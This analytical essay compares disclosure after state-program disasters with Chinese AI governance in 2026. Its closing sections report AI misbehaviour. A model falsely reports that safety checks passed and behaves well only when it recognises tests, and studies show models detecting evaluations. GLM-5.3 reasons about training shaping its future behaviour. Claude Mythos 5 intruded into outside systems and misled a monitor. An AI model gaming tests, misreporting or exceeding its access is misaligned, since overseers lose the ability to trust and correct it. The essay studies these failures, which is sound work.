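CAAC has not explained how publishing a report would threaten national security. Some discretion is arguably reasonable, because publicity about a suicide can encourage imitation and Annex 13 restricts the release of cockpit recordings. But investigators can describe what happened without releasing the audio. The party congress seven months after the crash might have encouraged silence in 2022, but it cannot explain why CAAC was still silent in 2026.

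### What is lost without a report

CAAC may have learned from the crash privately. It has the recordings and can change its rules without telling the public. IATA recorded no deaths in North Asian airline accidents from 2023 to 2025, so the secrecy has not visibly reduced safety.

Other countries cannot learn as much from a crash that remains unexplained. In March 2015 the first officer of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing 150 people. French investigators published their final report within a year. They examined how he had kept flying despite mental illness, and why pilots hide such problems when reporting them could end their careers. Many airlines had begun requiring two people in the cockpit at all times even before the report came out.

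Flight 5735 had three pilots aboard, so that rule may not have been enough. A proper report could show who was in the cockpit, how long the others had to react and whether anyone had noticed warning signs. Airlines could use the answers to decide whether to change training, medical checks or the design of the fuel switches.

The silence also makes Chinese safety claims harder to check. In 2007 the FAA's head, Marion Blakey, praised the Chinese authorities for recognising early that there was no place for secrets in aviation safety. In 2022 the authorities still allowed foreign investigators to work on the recorders, so technical cooperation had continued. But the victims' families have had no official explanation, and rumours have singled out one of the pilots, whom the recording might implicate or clear.

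## Is this a Chinese problem or a problem of any state program in a hurry?

State programs in other countries rush too. The clearest record of a political deadline causing deaths in a rocket program is Soviet, and American managers launched the space shuttle Challenger over their engineers' objections. Countries differ more in how soon the public learns what happened than in whether they rush, though the United States took decades to admit the harm its nuclear tests had done.

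### The Nedelin disaster

On October 24, 1960, a new Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-16, exploded on its pad at Baikonur in Kazakhstan with about 250 people nearby. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces and chaired the commission in charge of the test, was among the dead.

Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, citing the rocket designer Boris Chertok, reports that the first launch was due in July 1961 until Nedelin moved it forward to before November 7, 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik revolution. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the missile had faults from the day testing began at the range. On October 23, after the crew fuelled it, propellant leaked at more than 140 drops a minute. Then a wiring fault burst the wrong seals between the tanks and the engines, so the missile could stay fuelled for only two days.

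The head of the test range, General Konstantin Gerchik, later said that his team had proposed draining the missile and taking it off the pad, but their superiors refused. Nedelin reportedly shouted that a nuclear war would leave no time for such things. The crew repaired the missile with its tanks full. On the day of the launch, the Kremlin telephoned at least twice to ask when the missile would fly, and Nedelin sat down within 20 metres of it. About half an hour before the scheduled liftoff, someone reset a switch and ignited the second-stage engine, which burned through the full tank below.

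The official lists add up to 92 dead. Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo*, a NASA history of the Soviet space program, gives 126 and notes estimates as high as 165. Soviet newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the victims' families to tell the same story. According to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*, an Italian news agency reported the explosion that December, and the CIA had connected it to the R-16 by 1965. The story first appeared in the Soviet press in 1989, in the magazine *Ogonyok*, after Mikhail Gorbachev had loosened censorship.

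The missile engineers could learn from the R-16 accident even while their government was hiding it. An official commission traced the accident to the control system and recommended more tests, a safer order of work and better safety measures. It also wanted launches to resume the next month. The R-16 first flew in February 1961 and entered service that November.

### The Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings in the joints of a booster rocket had failed in the cold.

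NASA struggled to fly nine missions in 1985, but it scheduled 15 for 1986 and wanted to fly 24 a year by 1990. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Challenger had needed about 300 parts and that technicians had taken 45 of them from other shuttles. NASA also held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous mission was still in orbit, so reviewers could not consider the O-ring damage that inspectors later found on that mission's boosters.

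The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). The forecast for launch time was 26°F. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) describes how NASA managers pushed back during a conference call. One, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The managers objected that the engineers could not prove the seals would fail, which reversed the usual burden of proof. Thiokol's executives overruled the engineers. The company's $800 million contract was up for renewal and carried a $10 million penalty for delays caused by the boosters.

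The engineers' case was less clear that night than it looks now, because hot gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. But the senior officials who approved the launch never heard that anyone at Thiokol had objected. They also didn't know that the booster managers had waived their own formal launch restriction over the O-rings for six flights in a row.

Rumours soon spread that NASA had hurried the Challenger launch so that the crew could speak to the president during his State of the Union address. The Rogers Commission questioned everyone involved in the launch decision, and all testified under oath that there had been no outside pressure. It also found that NASA had planned no such broadcast. The Xichang rocket crash, four days before Chinese New Year, raises a similar suspicion, but no public inquiry has questioned its launch team under oath.

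Sworn testimony can still mislead, as it did when the first NASA witnesses left out the engineers' objections. On February 10 the engineers' supervisor, Allan McDonald, stood up at the back of a closed hearing and told the commission about them. National Public Radio broadcast a detailed account on February 20, 23 days after the accident. Thiokol demoted McDonald, but after members of Congress threatened to cut the company off from NASA contracts, it put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Chen Xing, the hydrologist who lost his job for criticising Henan's dams, had no legislature to protect him.

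NASA's correction did not last, despite the quick disclosure. The agency changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. But after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators again blamed barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion".

### Two rockets that failed within 23 seconds

American rocket programs have been better at protecting people on the ground. *A Tale of Two Failures* (Lloyd, 2005), a presentation by a senior official in NASA's safety office, compares the Xichang disaster with the loss of an American Delta II at Cape Canaveral on January 17, 1997. The Xichang rocket flew for 22 seconds. One of the Delta's boosters ruptured, and within 23 seconds of launch the rocket had exploded or its safety system had destroyed it, but nobody at Cape Canaveral was hurt.

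Lloyd credits a safety organisation that was independent of the team trying to reach orbit. It had calculated where debris could fall and kept people out of the area. It allowed launches only when the wind would carry toxic gas away from people and the weather would not focus a blast on distant windows. The Delta's destruct system did not depend on the rocket's other equipment, and its designers had to show it was at least 99.9 percent reliable. It blew up the first stage automatically, and safety officers then sent commands to destroy the upper stages. At Xichang, controllers could not trigger the destruct system for the first 15 seconds of flight.

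The two accidents differed in more than these precautions. Cape Canaveral is on the coast, so the toxic cloud could drift out to sea, and the Delta's main stage burned kerosene. Lloyd was unsure whether the Chinese rocket had a destruct system, and he repeated accounts of more than 100 deaths that the better evidence does not support.

The Americans were lucky as well. A large piece of burning propellant landed by a blockhouse with more than 70 people inside. A safety analysis in 1991 had found the building too weak, so the range had piled earth against it, without which the propellant would have broken through. The range also planned to move the staff, and this was the last launch before the move. It had adopted a rule that month to keep cars out of the danger area but did not enforce it, which contributed to $429,000 in damage.

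A government can introduce all of these precautions without elections or a free press, and China did tighten its evacuation rules after 1996. Some of the difference between the two accidents therefore came from engineering practice, which one country can copy from another.

### Fallout in Utah and the Pacific

The United States began testing nuclear weapons in Nevada in January 1951, during the Korean War, because a domestic site was cheaper than one in the Pacific. Seegmiller explains in *Nuclear Testing and the Downwinders* that the testers usually waited for winds that would blow fallout away from Las Vegas and California. Those winds carried it over the ranches and small towns of southern Utah.

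Seegmiller describes the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear tests, as having a "nothing-must-stop-the-tests" attitude. Its scientists had known since 1947 that fallout could kill. The AEC did set limits, and its minutes from 1955 show commissioners telling a general to follow approved safety criteria when deciding on a test that might drop slight fallout near St. George, Utah. But Deseret News' *AEC concealed cause of sheep deaths* reports that the AEC did not try to evacuate people downwind.

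In the spring of 1953, fallout landed on 18,000 to 20,000 sheep that ranchers were moving across Nevada. The sheep developed burns around their mouths, many lambs were stillborn, and some ranchers lost a third of their herds. At the pens, a county official's radiation meter went off the scale. The Atomic Energy Commission reportedly made its scientists remove any suggestion of radiation damage from their field reports. The press was free to raise the danger, and a local newspaper printed a university student's long warning that year, but the government kept the evidence secret.

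The ranchers sued and lost in 1956, after government experts testified that radiation could not have contributed to the deaths. In 1979, congressional hearings exposed what the government had withheld. The judge who had ruled against the ranchers then found that government lawyers and employees had committed "a species of fraud" on his court and granted a new trial. An appeals court reversed him. Nearly 1,200 people also sued over cancers and other illnesses, and a judge awarded damages to some of them in 1984. According to LSU Law Center's *Atomic Fallout Cases*, the appeals court held that the government was immune because its decisions about the tests were discretionary.

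The courts therefore heard the victims' claims but awarded them no money. In 1990, 37 years after the sheep died, Congress apologised and set up a $100 million compensation fund. By September 1994 the fund had approved 1,003 claims and denied 829. The number of people the fallout killed is still uncertain. According to the journalist Susan Stranaham, an earlier federal task force concluded that the fallout had "in all probability caused a small number of cases of death or disease", and the White House promptly disbanded the group.

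The truth about one nuclear test in the Pacific came out faster because the fallout reached foreigners. The wind forecast worsened the night before the Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, but the task force went ahead. The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, and fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard. The boat reached home two weeks later, and a Japanese newspaper broke the story.

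### Chernobyl

The pressure at Chernobyl came from electricity demand more than from any political deadline. On April 25, 1986, the plant's staff planned to test reactor 4's emergency power supply while shutting the reactor down for maintenance. The grid controller in Kyiv needed the electricity and asked them to wait about nine hours, so the test fell to a night crew who had not prepared for it. Skipping it would have meant waiting for another shutdown. The crew ran the test with the reactor dangerously unstable. Accounts conflict on whether any operators objected.

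The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of April 28, after detectors at a Swedish nuclear plant had picked up the fallout, and Kyiv still held its May Day parade three days later.

The cause took much longer to emerge. Soviet specialists had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. They had neither fixed the fault nor made sure operators understood it. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation told the IAEA in surprising detail how the accident had unfolded, but put most of the blame on the operators. The IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted this at first, but in 1992 they gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

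### How long did the truth take?

The table adds three Chinese cases to the foreign ones.

| Event | Country | Wait for the main facts | What brought them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet Union | 3 days for the accident, 6 years for a fair account of the design | Swedish detectors, then international review |
| Challenger, 1986 | United States | 23 days | An engineer, an inquiry and the press |
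| SARS in Beijing, 2003 | China | 7 weeks | A retired surgeon and a foreign magazine |
| Wenzhou train crash, 2011 | China | 5 months | Public anger and an official inquiry |
| Nevada sheep deaths, 1953 | United States | 26 years | Declassified files and Congress |
| Nedelin disaster, 1960 | Soviet Union | 29 years | Looser censorship |
| Banqiao dam collapse, 1975 | China | 30 years | Release of official figures |

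The United States, the Soviet Union and China have each disclosed some disasters quickly and hidden others for a generation. The quick disclosures mostly followed events with witnesses the government could not silence, such as television viewers, foreign scientists or passengers with phones. Two of the three longest delays in disclosure involved nuclear weapons or the missiles that carried them, where American officials could invoke national security much as Soviet and Chinese officials did.

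Independent institutions made more difference to the aftermath. The Challenger commission published its findings within five months and quoted at length from testimony naming the managers who had overruled the engineers. The Utah ranchers had a lawyer who could press their case for decades and a Congress that could eventually demand the files. Their Soviet counterparts had to wait for the political system to change, and people downwind of Lop Nur still have no official account of their exposure.

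### Comparisons across many countries

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has had a major famine. Elections and newspapers put a government at political risk when people go hungry, and newspapers also report where people are starving. Mao's government had neither free elections nor a free press in 1959. In 2002, Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found that Indian state governments gave out more food and disaster relief after crop failures and floods in states where more people read newspapers. Because all the states belonged to one democracy, differences between national political systems cannot explain the result, though states with more newspaper readers may also differ in other ways.

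In 2005 Matthew Kahn compared deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. If autocracies leave more deaths out of their statistics than democracies do, the true gap between them is larger.

These studies concern famines, floods and earthquakes, and a government under a deadline to launch a rocket faces different choices. Sen also pointed out that a free press is good at forcing a response to a sudden catastrophe but much less effective against harm that builds up slowly, as the people of southern Utah found. He and Jean Drèze calculated that ordinary hunger and poor health care caused so many more deaths in India than in China that every eight years or so the difference exceeded the total death toll of China's great famine.

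### Chosen cases and hidden ones

Writers who warn about China's safety culture usually choose cases that went badly, which can make deadlines look more dangerous than they are. Suppose 80 out of 100 state programs have a political deadline, and one program in ten ends in disaster whether it has a deadline or not. Eight of the ten disasters will then involve a deadline. Someone who studied only the disasters would probably blame the deadlines, although they made no difference here. The comparison also has to include hurried programs that went well, such as the Beijing–Shanghai railway, which opened in time for a Communist Party anniversary and has had no known fatal passenger crash.

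Secrecy distorts the comparison in the opposite direction, by making a country look safer. Suppose an open country has 100 accidental deaths and reports 90, while a secretive one of the same size has 120 and reports 60. The secretive country reports a third fewer deaths even though it had a fifth more. Nobody knows how many disasters go unreported, so there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

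Secrecy also hides the causes of publicly known accidents. The evidence of schedule pressure on Challenger is detailed because investigators could demand documents and publish them. If people counted only documented cases of schedule pressure, the United States could look more reckless than China simply because it investigated more openly.

The foreign cases here, like the Chinese ones, are famous disasters, so they can show that other states make the same mistakes but not how often. A fair test would list large state programs in several countries, record which had deadlines, and only then look at their accidents and compare them. For China, that would require records of failures that the government has never released.

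## How are targets and safety handled in Chinese AI today?

The Chinese government's plans and rules for AI are mostly public, unlike its records of past failures. As of December 2026, the government's targets with deadlines are mainly about getting people and businesses to use AI. Regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, but no published rule clearly lets them stop a company from training a dangerous model.

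### What the targets cover

The oldest goal still in force dates from 2017, when the government said that China should become a global centre for AI innovation by 2030 (Ding 2025, *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*). This is the closest thing to a dated target for frontier capability, meaning what the most advanced models can do. But it is loose enough that officials could claim to have met it by citing patents, the number of companies or model rankings.

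The more precise targets are for AI adoption. In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus", a policy of spreading AI through six areas, which CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* lists as technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation.

| Target | Date | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Global centre for AI innovation | 2030 | Frontier capability, loosely |
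| Smart devices and AI agents in more than 70 percent use | 2027 | Adoption |
| The same, more than 90 percent | 2030 | Adoption |
| "Deepen and expand" AI Plus, under the five-year plan | 2026–2030 | Adoption |
| An "intelligent" economy and society | 2035 | Adoption |

None of these is a date for building AGI. In a party magazine article that quotes the five-year plan, Yang Jianlei (2026) describes AI as a new tool of production and tells readers not to mistake it for an independent mind. This somewhat supports the view that the leadership mostly wants applied AI.

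### Is there a central AGI program?

The same article also supports the opposing view, because Yang Jianlei wants China to use the "new whole-nation system" for AI, which can pay for basic research that is slow and may fail. According to an October headline in Caixin (2026), a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan has begun investing. Johnson's argument that AGI has become a planning goal is based on policies like these.

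But competing companies build the leading models. Zhou Li (2026), in an essay on global AI governance, describes three released in quick succession. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and independent testers ranked it fourth among 189 models. DeepSeek followed in August with the full version of V4 Pro, and Zhipu has released GLM-5.3. All three companies published their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run them. A secret national project like the atomic bomb program would be unlikely to publish its results.

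Some of these companies do want very powerful AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu hopes to make its next model "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors, "a very plain idea". It seems to jacquesthibs that Chinese companies are starting to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

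The public evidence therefore fits state-supported competition better than a single program. A secret military project could still exist alongside the companies, and the leadership could later merge the companies' work.

### Filing and testing before release

The main binding rules apply when a company offers AI to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship, enforces them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess their risks and file their algorithms with the CAC. Penalties range from fines to suspension of the business to criminal charges. By October 2025 China had approved thousands of filings.

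China added content testing with its 2023 rules for generative AI. Under the accompanying standard, a company has to assemble banks of test questions. Its model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it must not answer, many of which are political, and no more than 5 percent of the harmless ones.

These rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a company can train a model and use it internally before it has to file anything. Open weights create another gap, because the CAC can suspend a chatbot but nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

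### The safety framework

China's fullest official account of AI's dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes it under the CAC's guidance and released the first version in September 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in that version the committee could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. In the 2025 version, the committee added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control.

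Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new principle a "major leap" in a commentary quoted by China Daily. The Carnegie Endowment found that experts from leading research labs, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, had contributed to the 2025 version. Their involvement makes it more likely that companies will take that version seriously, and also that companies had some say in how demanding it became.

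TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026 (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* ["AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released"], 2026). Gabriel Wagner, who writes for the research organisation Concordia AI, told reporters that it covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks using frontier models, and recursive self-improvement (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

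The framework is guidance, so a company cannot lose its licence for ignoring it. Officials have also disagreed about how urgent its worst scenarios are. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

### Agents, incidents and the planned law

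In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The agencies named "operational loss of control" among the risks. The guidelines set expectations for how agents behave but do not limit what a company may train.

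The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can write binding rules quickly when it understands the harm. It and four other agencies completed a regulation on AI companions on April 10, four months after the first draft. The rules took effect on July 15 and include a ban on AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

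Incident reporting is less developed. General cybersecurity rules already require companies to report serious network incidents within hours. In September 2025 a standards body added guidelines for grading and responding to AI incidents, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they mention frontier risks only briefly. Incidents are usually graded by the damage they cause. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), for example, uses a definition of catastrophe that includes billions of dollars in losses, and matches it to the top tier of China's disaster relief plan. It is unclear whether a company would have to report a model that deceived its testers but caused no damage.

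China still has no national AI law. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one. Caixin reports that she also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which could in principle include training.

Chinese authorities have made similar promises before. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported one in May, and the national legislature included an AI law in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* found that no official draft had appeared. It added that a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI risks for the first time but gives companies no detailed duties.

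Legal scholars have written their own drafts of an AI law. A group at Nanjing University wants a short law that sets out principles and leaves the details to later regulations. Other scholars have used their proposals to draw attention to extreme risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

| Rule | Who enforces it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and content tests | CAC | A public service, but not training |
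| Safety framework 3.0 | Nobody (guidance) | Nothing directly |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | CAC and other agencies | At most an agent's use, but not training |
| AI incident guidelines, 2025 | Nobody (guidance) | Nothing directly |
| Comprehensive AI law | Undecided | Undecided |

The party leadership could probably stop a training run with a phone call, though Beijing is not publicly known to have done so for safety reasons. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, argues in The News International that Beijing's central authority over infrastructure and business may help it respond better than Washington to an AI disaster. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment replies that neither government looks ready for a real loss of control.

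The United States has no such rule either. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could threaten human survival.

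Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. According to jacquesthibs, however, the warning may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers read the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

The rest of the essay supports the cautious reading. The warning takes up one sentence, after longer passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military AI. Qing Yuan gives much more space to the gap between rich and poor countries and to the slow, fragmented state of international rules on AI. The essay proposes firm safety limits and human control of AI, but also room for companies to experiment, and it never recommends slowing down. It suggests that cooperation begin with less sensitive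 subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

Still, the sentence was deliberate. *Qiushi*'s website ran the passage again on November 27, and the essay followed a July speech in which Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded in May, thought that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that the leaders had not made up their minds. The essay suggests that they now allow a prominent party journal to discuss the worst outcomes openly, but it does not show what they would give up to avoid those outcomes.

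### The rejected slowdown and the incident channel

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would need China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering", and state media called the idea a Cold War playbook.

Beijing had reason to distrust this offer because Amodei also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies and supported export controls on advanced chips. By accepting, China would have agreed to stay behind. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a slowdown on equal terms. Wagner thinks Amodei and the Chinese government agree on more than people assume.

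Chinese scientists can also argue publicly for caution. The AI researcher Zeng Yi told the *People's Daily* (2026), the party's main newspaper, that it would be better to slow down a little and build a solid foundation for safety than to rush. He doubted that today's methods of training models on human feedback would work on a superintelligence. By contrast, the railways ministry told Zhao Jian to keep quiet when he criticised the pace of high-speed rail. But Zhao was criticising a specific Chinese program, while Zeng was talking about the world in general. Zeng also said that technologically advanced developed countries had a particular duty to prevent the blind development of superintelligence.

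When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither side agreed to slow anything down, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Trump wrote before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, he said they would create "joint guardrails", but China's short account of the meeting added little detail. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a November 23 discussion of how the two countries were putting the dialogue and the channel into practice.

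The channel might prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it connects the two capitals, so it is of little use if a laboratory or local government doesn't report the accident to its own capital. In December 2019, Beijing learned how serious the Wuhan outbreak was only after notices leaked.

### How do these arrangements compare with earlier programs?

The CAC does not build AI models, so it is further removed from the industry than the railways ministry was from its own trains before 2013. It has less in common with the nuclear regulator, because its experience is mainly in controlling information and it shares responsibility for AI with the NDRC, the industry and science ministries, the security agencies and the army. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar problem in the United States, where no single institution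 is clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release.

*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that the industry ministry is also organising ethics reviews in several cities. But even many standards can't replace a single office with the authority to refuse approval. The NDRC, which promised the new law, also plans economic growth, so it would be a poor choice to enforce safety rules that slow companies down.

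China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has no equivalent of the nuclear regulator's inspectors. The Carnegie Endowment traces the association to a small group of scientists who began raising concerns in the late 2010s. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says it could be the start of something important but leaves open whether it is mostly talk.

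Foreign reviewers helped make Chinese rockets, reactors and airliners safer, and open weights give them unusual access to Chinese AI models. In August the British AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 could get around the institute's test enclosure. Outsiders can run such tests without asking Beijing, but too late to prevent the model's release. Unlike the satellite insurers in 1996, they cannot withhold anything the company needs. Chinese standards allow but do not require developers to hire outside assessors. American companies have also had trouble arranging outside testing. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed early in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*.

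Competition between companies could help or hurt safety. Because several firms build advanced models, the government can punish one without abandoning a national goal, much as the aviation regulator could fine an airline. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also lists steps that companies have taken themselves, such as a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of GLM-5.3. But a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Local governments offer AI companies money and cheap rent, so they may be as reluctant to police these companies as coal counties were to police the mines they depended on for taxes.

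The fixed dates affect adoption most directly. The first is 2027, the year of the next party congress. Officials could meet a 70 percent target honestly, or by counting every phone with an AI assistant, which would do little harm. It would be more dangerous if a hospital or power company deployed an unreliable AI agent because its managers needed to report progress. No known order or testimony shows that a target has shortened a safety test at a Chinese AI company, so for now this pressure is only an inference from the dates.

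## Would learning from accidents work for hidden AI failures?

Chinese programs corrected themselves best when a failure was sudden, public and traceable, like the rocket crash at Xichang. They did much worse when the harm was slow, spread out or easy to deny, like the fallout from Lop Nur or the rocket stages that still land near villages.

This pattern is only a tendency. Coal mining became much safer although officials could hide many of its deaths, and the China Eastern crash was sudden and public but remains unexplained. The tendency exists because a program is more likely to learn when somebody notices the failure, can find the cause and cannot pretend that nothing happened. All three conditions may be missing for a hidden AI failure, such as a wrong goal or concealed behaviour.

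A severe AI failure might also leave no chance to try again. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that developers may be unable to solve control by trial and error, because losing control of AI more powerful than people would be irreversible. This problem is separate from whether failures are hidden, since people could survive many hidden faults and slowly learn from them, while even an obvious failure could be impossible to recover from.

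### A model that recognises its tests

Suppose a company uses an AI model to write and check software. In one of every 1,000 jobs, the model reports that a program passed its safety checks when it failed them. The model's developer ran 2,000 tests before releasing it. The table compares a model that cannot tell tests from ordinary work with one that recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those.

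| | Recognises no tests | Recognises 90 percent of tests |
|---|---|---|
| False reports in use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| False reports in tests | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that 2,000 tests find nothing | 14% | 82% |

At a million jobs a day, either model would file about 1,000 false reports a day, but the second would probably have passed its tests. The developer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of catching it, and no number of tests would catch a model that recognised every one.

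These numbers are invented, but models do recognise tests. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, and measured how often they recognised the scenario as a test and adjusted their responses. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports rates of 60 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39 percent for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17 percent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, at nearly 80 percent. A routine coding job would probably be harder to recognise as a test than a fictional scenario about an AI facing shutdown.

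Models can start writing that they might be in a test without developers teaching them to. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows the company's o3 model through part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This stage aimed only to improve capability and came before any safety training. On tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of answers in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, even though the training had included no alignment tests.

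*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports an observation from Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI models for deception. In transcripts of standard behavioural tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.3, made by Zhipu, occasionally reasoned that developers might use its answers for training, so misbehaving now could make similar behaviour more likely later. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to provoke such reasoning.

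In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, so the finding is not a case of a hidden bad goal. But a model with a bad goal could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training wouldn't change the goal, and then pursue it after release. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards and grading during reinforcement learning. If they are right, it could appear in other models trained in similar ways.

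### Locating the fault

The first of the five technical conditions of closed-loop failure review is locating the fault, but the review can start only after someone knows there is a fault. In the worked example, someone first has to notice a false report, perhaps because a program the model approved later breaks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one of the fullest public investigations of an AI failure, covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

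Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which it found only in August. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Anthropic found nothing else as serious. No rocket investigator could search so widely, but the search relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models, which is a weakness.

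Anthropic also knew what to look for, because internet addresses leave a recognisable trace in a transcript. A false safety report, by contrast, may look exactly like a true one. Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors would reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and this misled the monitor too.

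At Xichang, investigators eventually traced the fault to a power module. When an AI model fails, investigators can find the conversation and the step where it went wrong, but finding what inside the model was responsible is much harder. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity and got only weak evidence about whether the model's written statements matched its internal state.

### Explaining it

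In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

Rerunning Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript with edited evidence had helped change the investigators' minds. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

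Those terms describe the behaviour well but do not explain what caused it. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause. The foreign experts who reviewed the Xichang investigation would not have accepted this as a complete explanation.

Explanations of hidden AI failures may improve. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. But it came out only on December 3, so it is too early to know whether investigators can use it to trace a fault in a leading model.

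### Reproducing it

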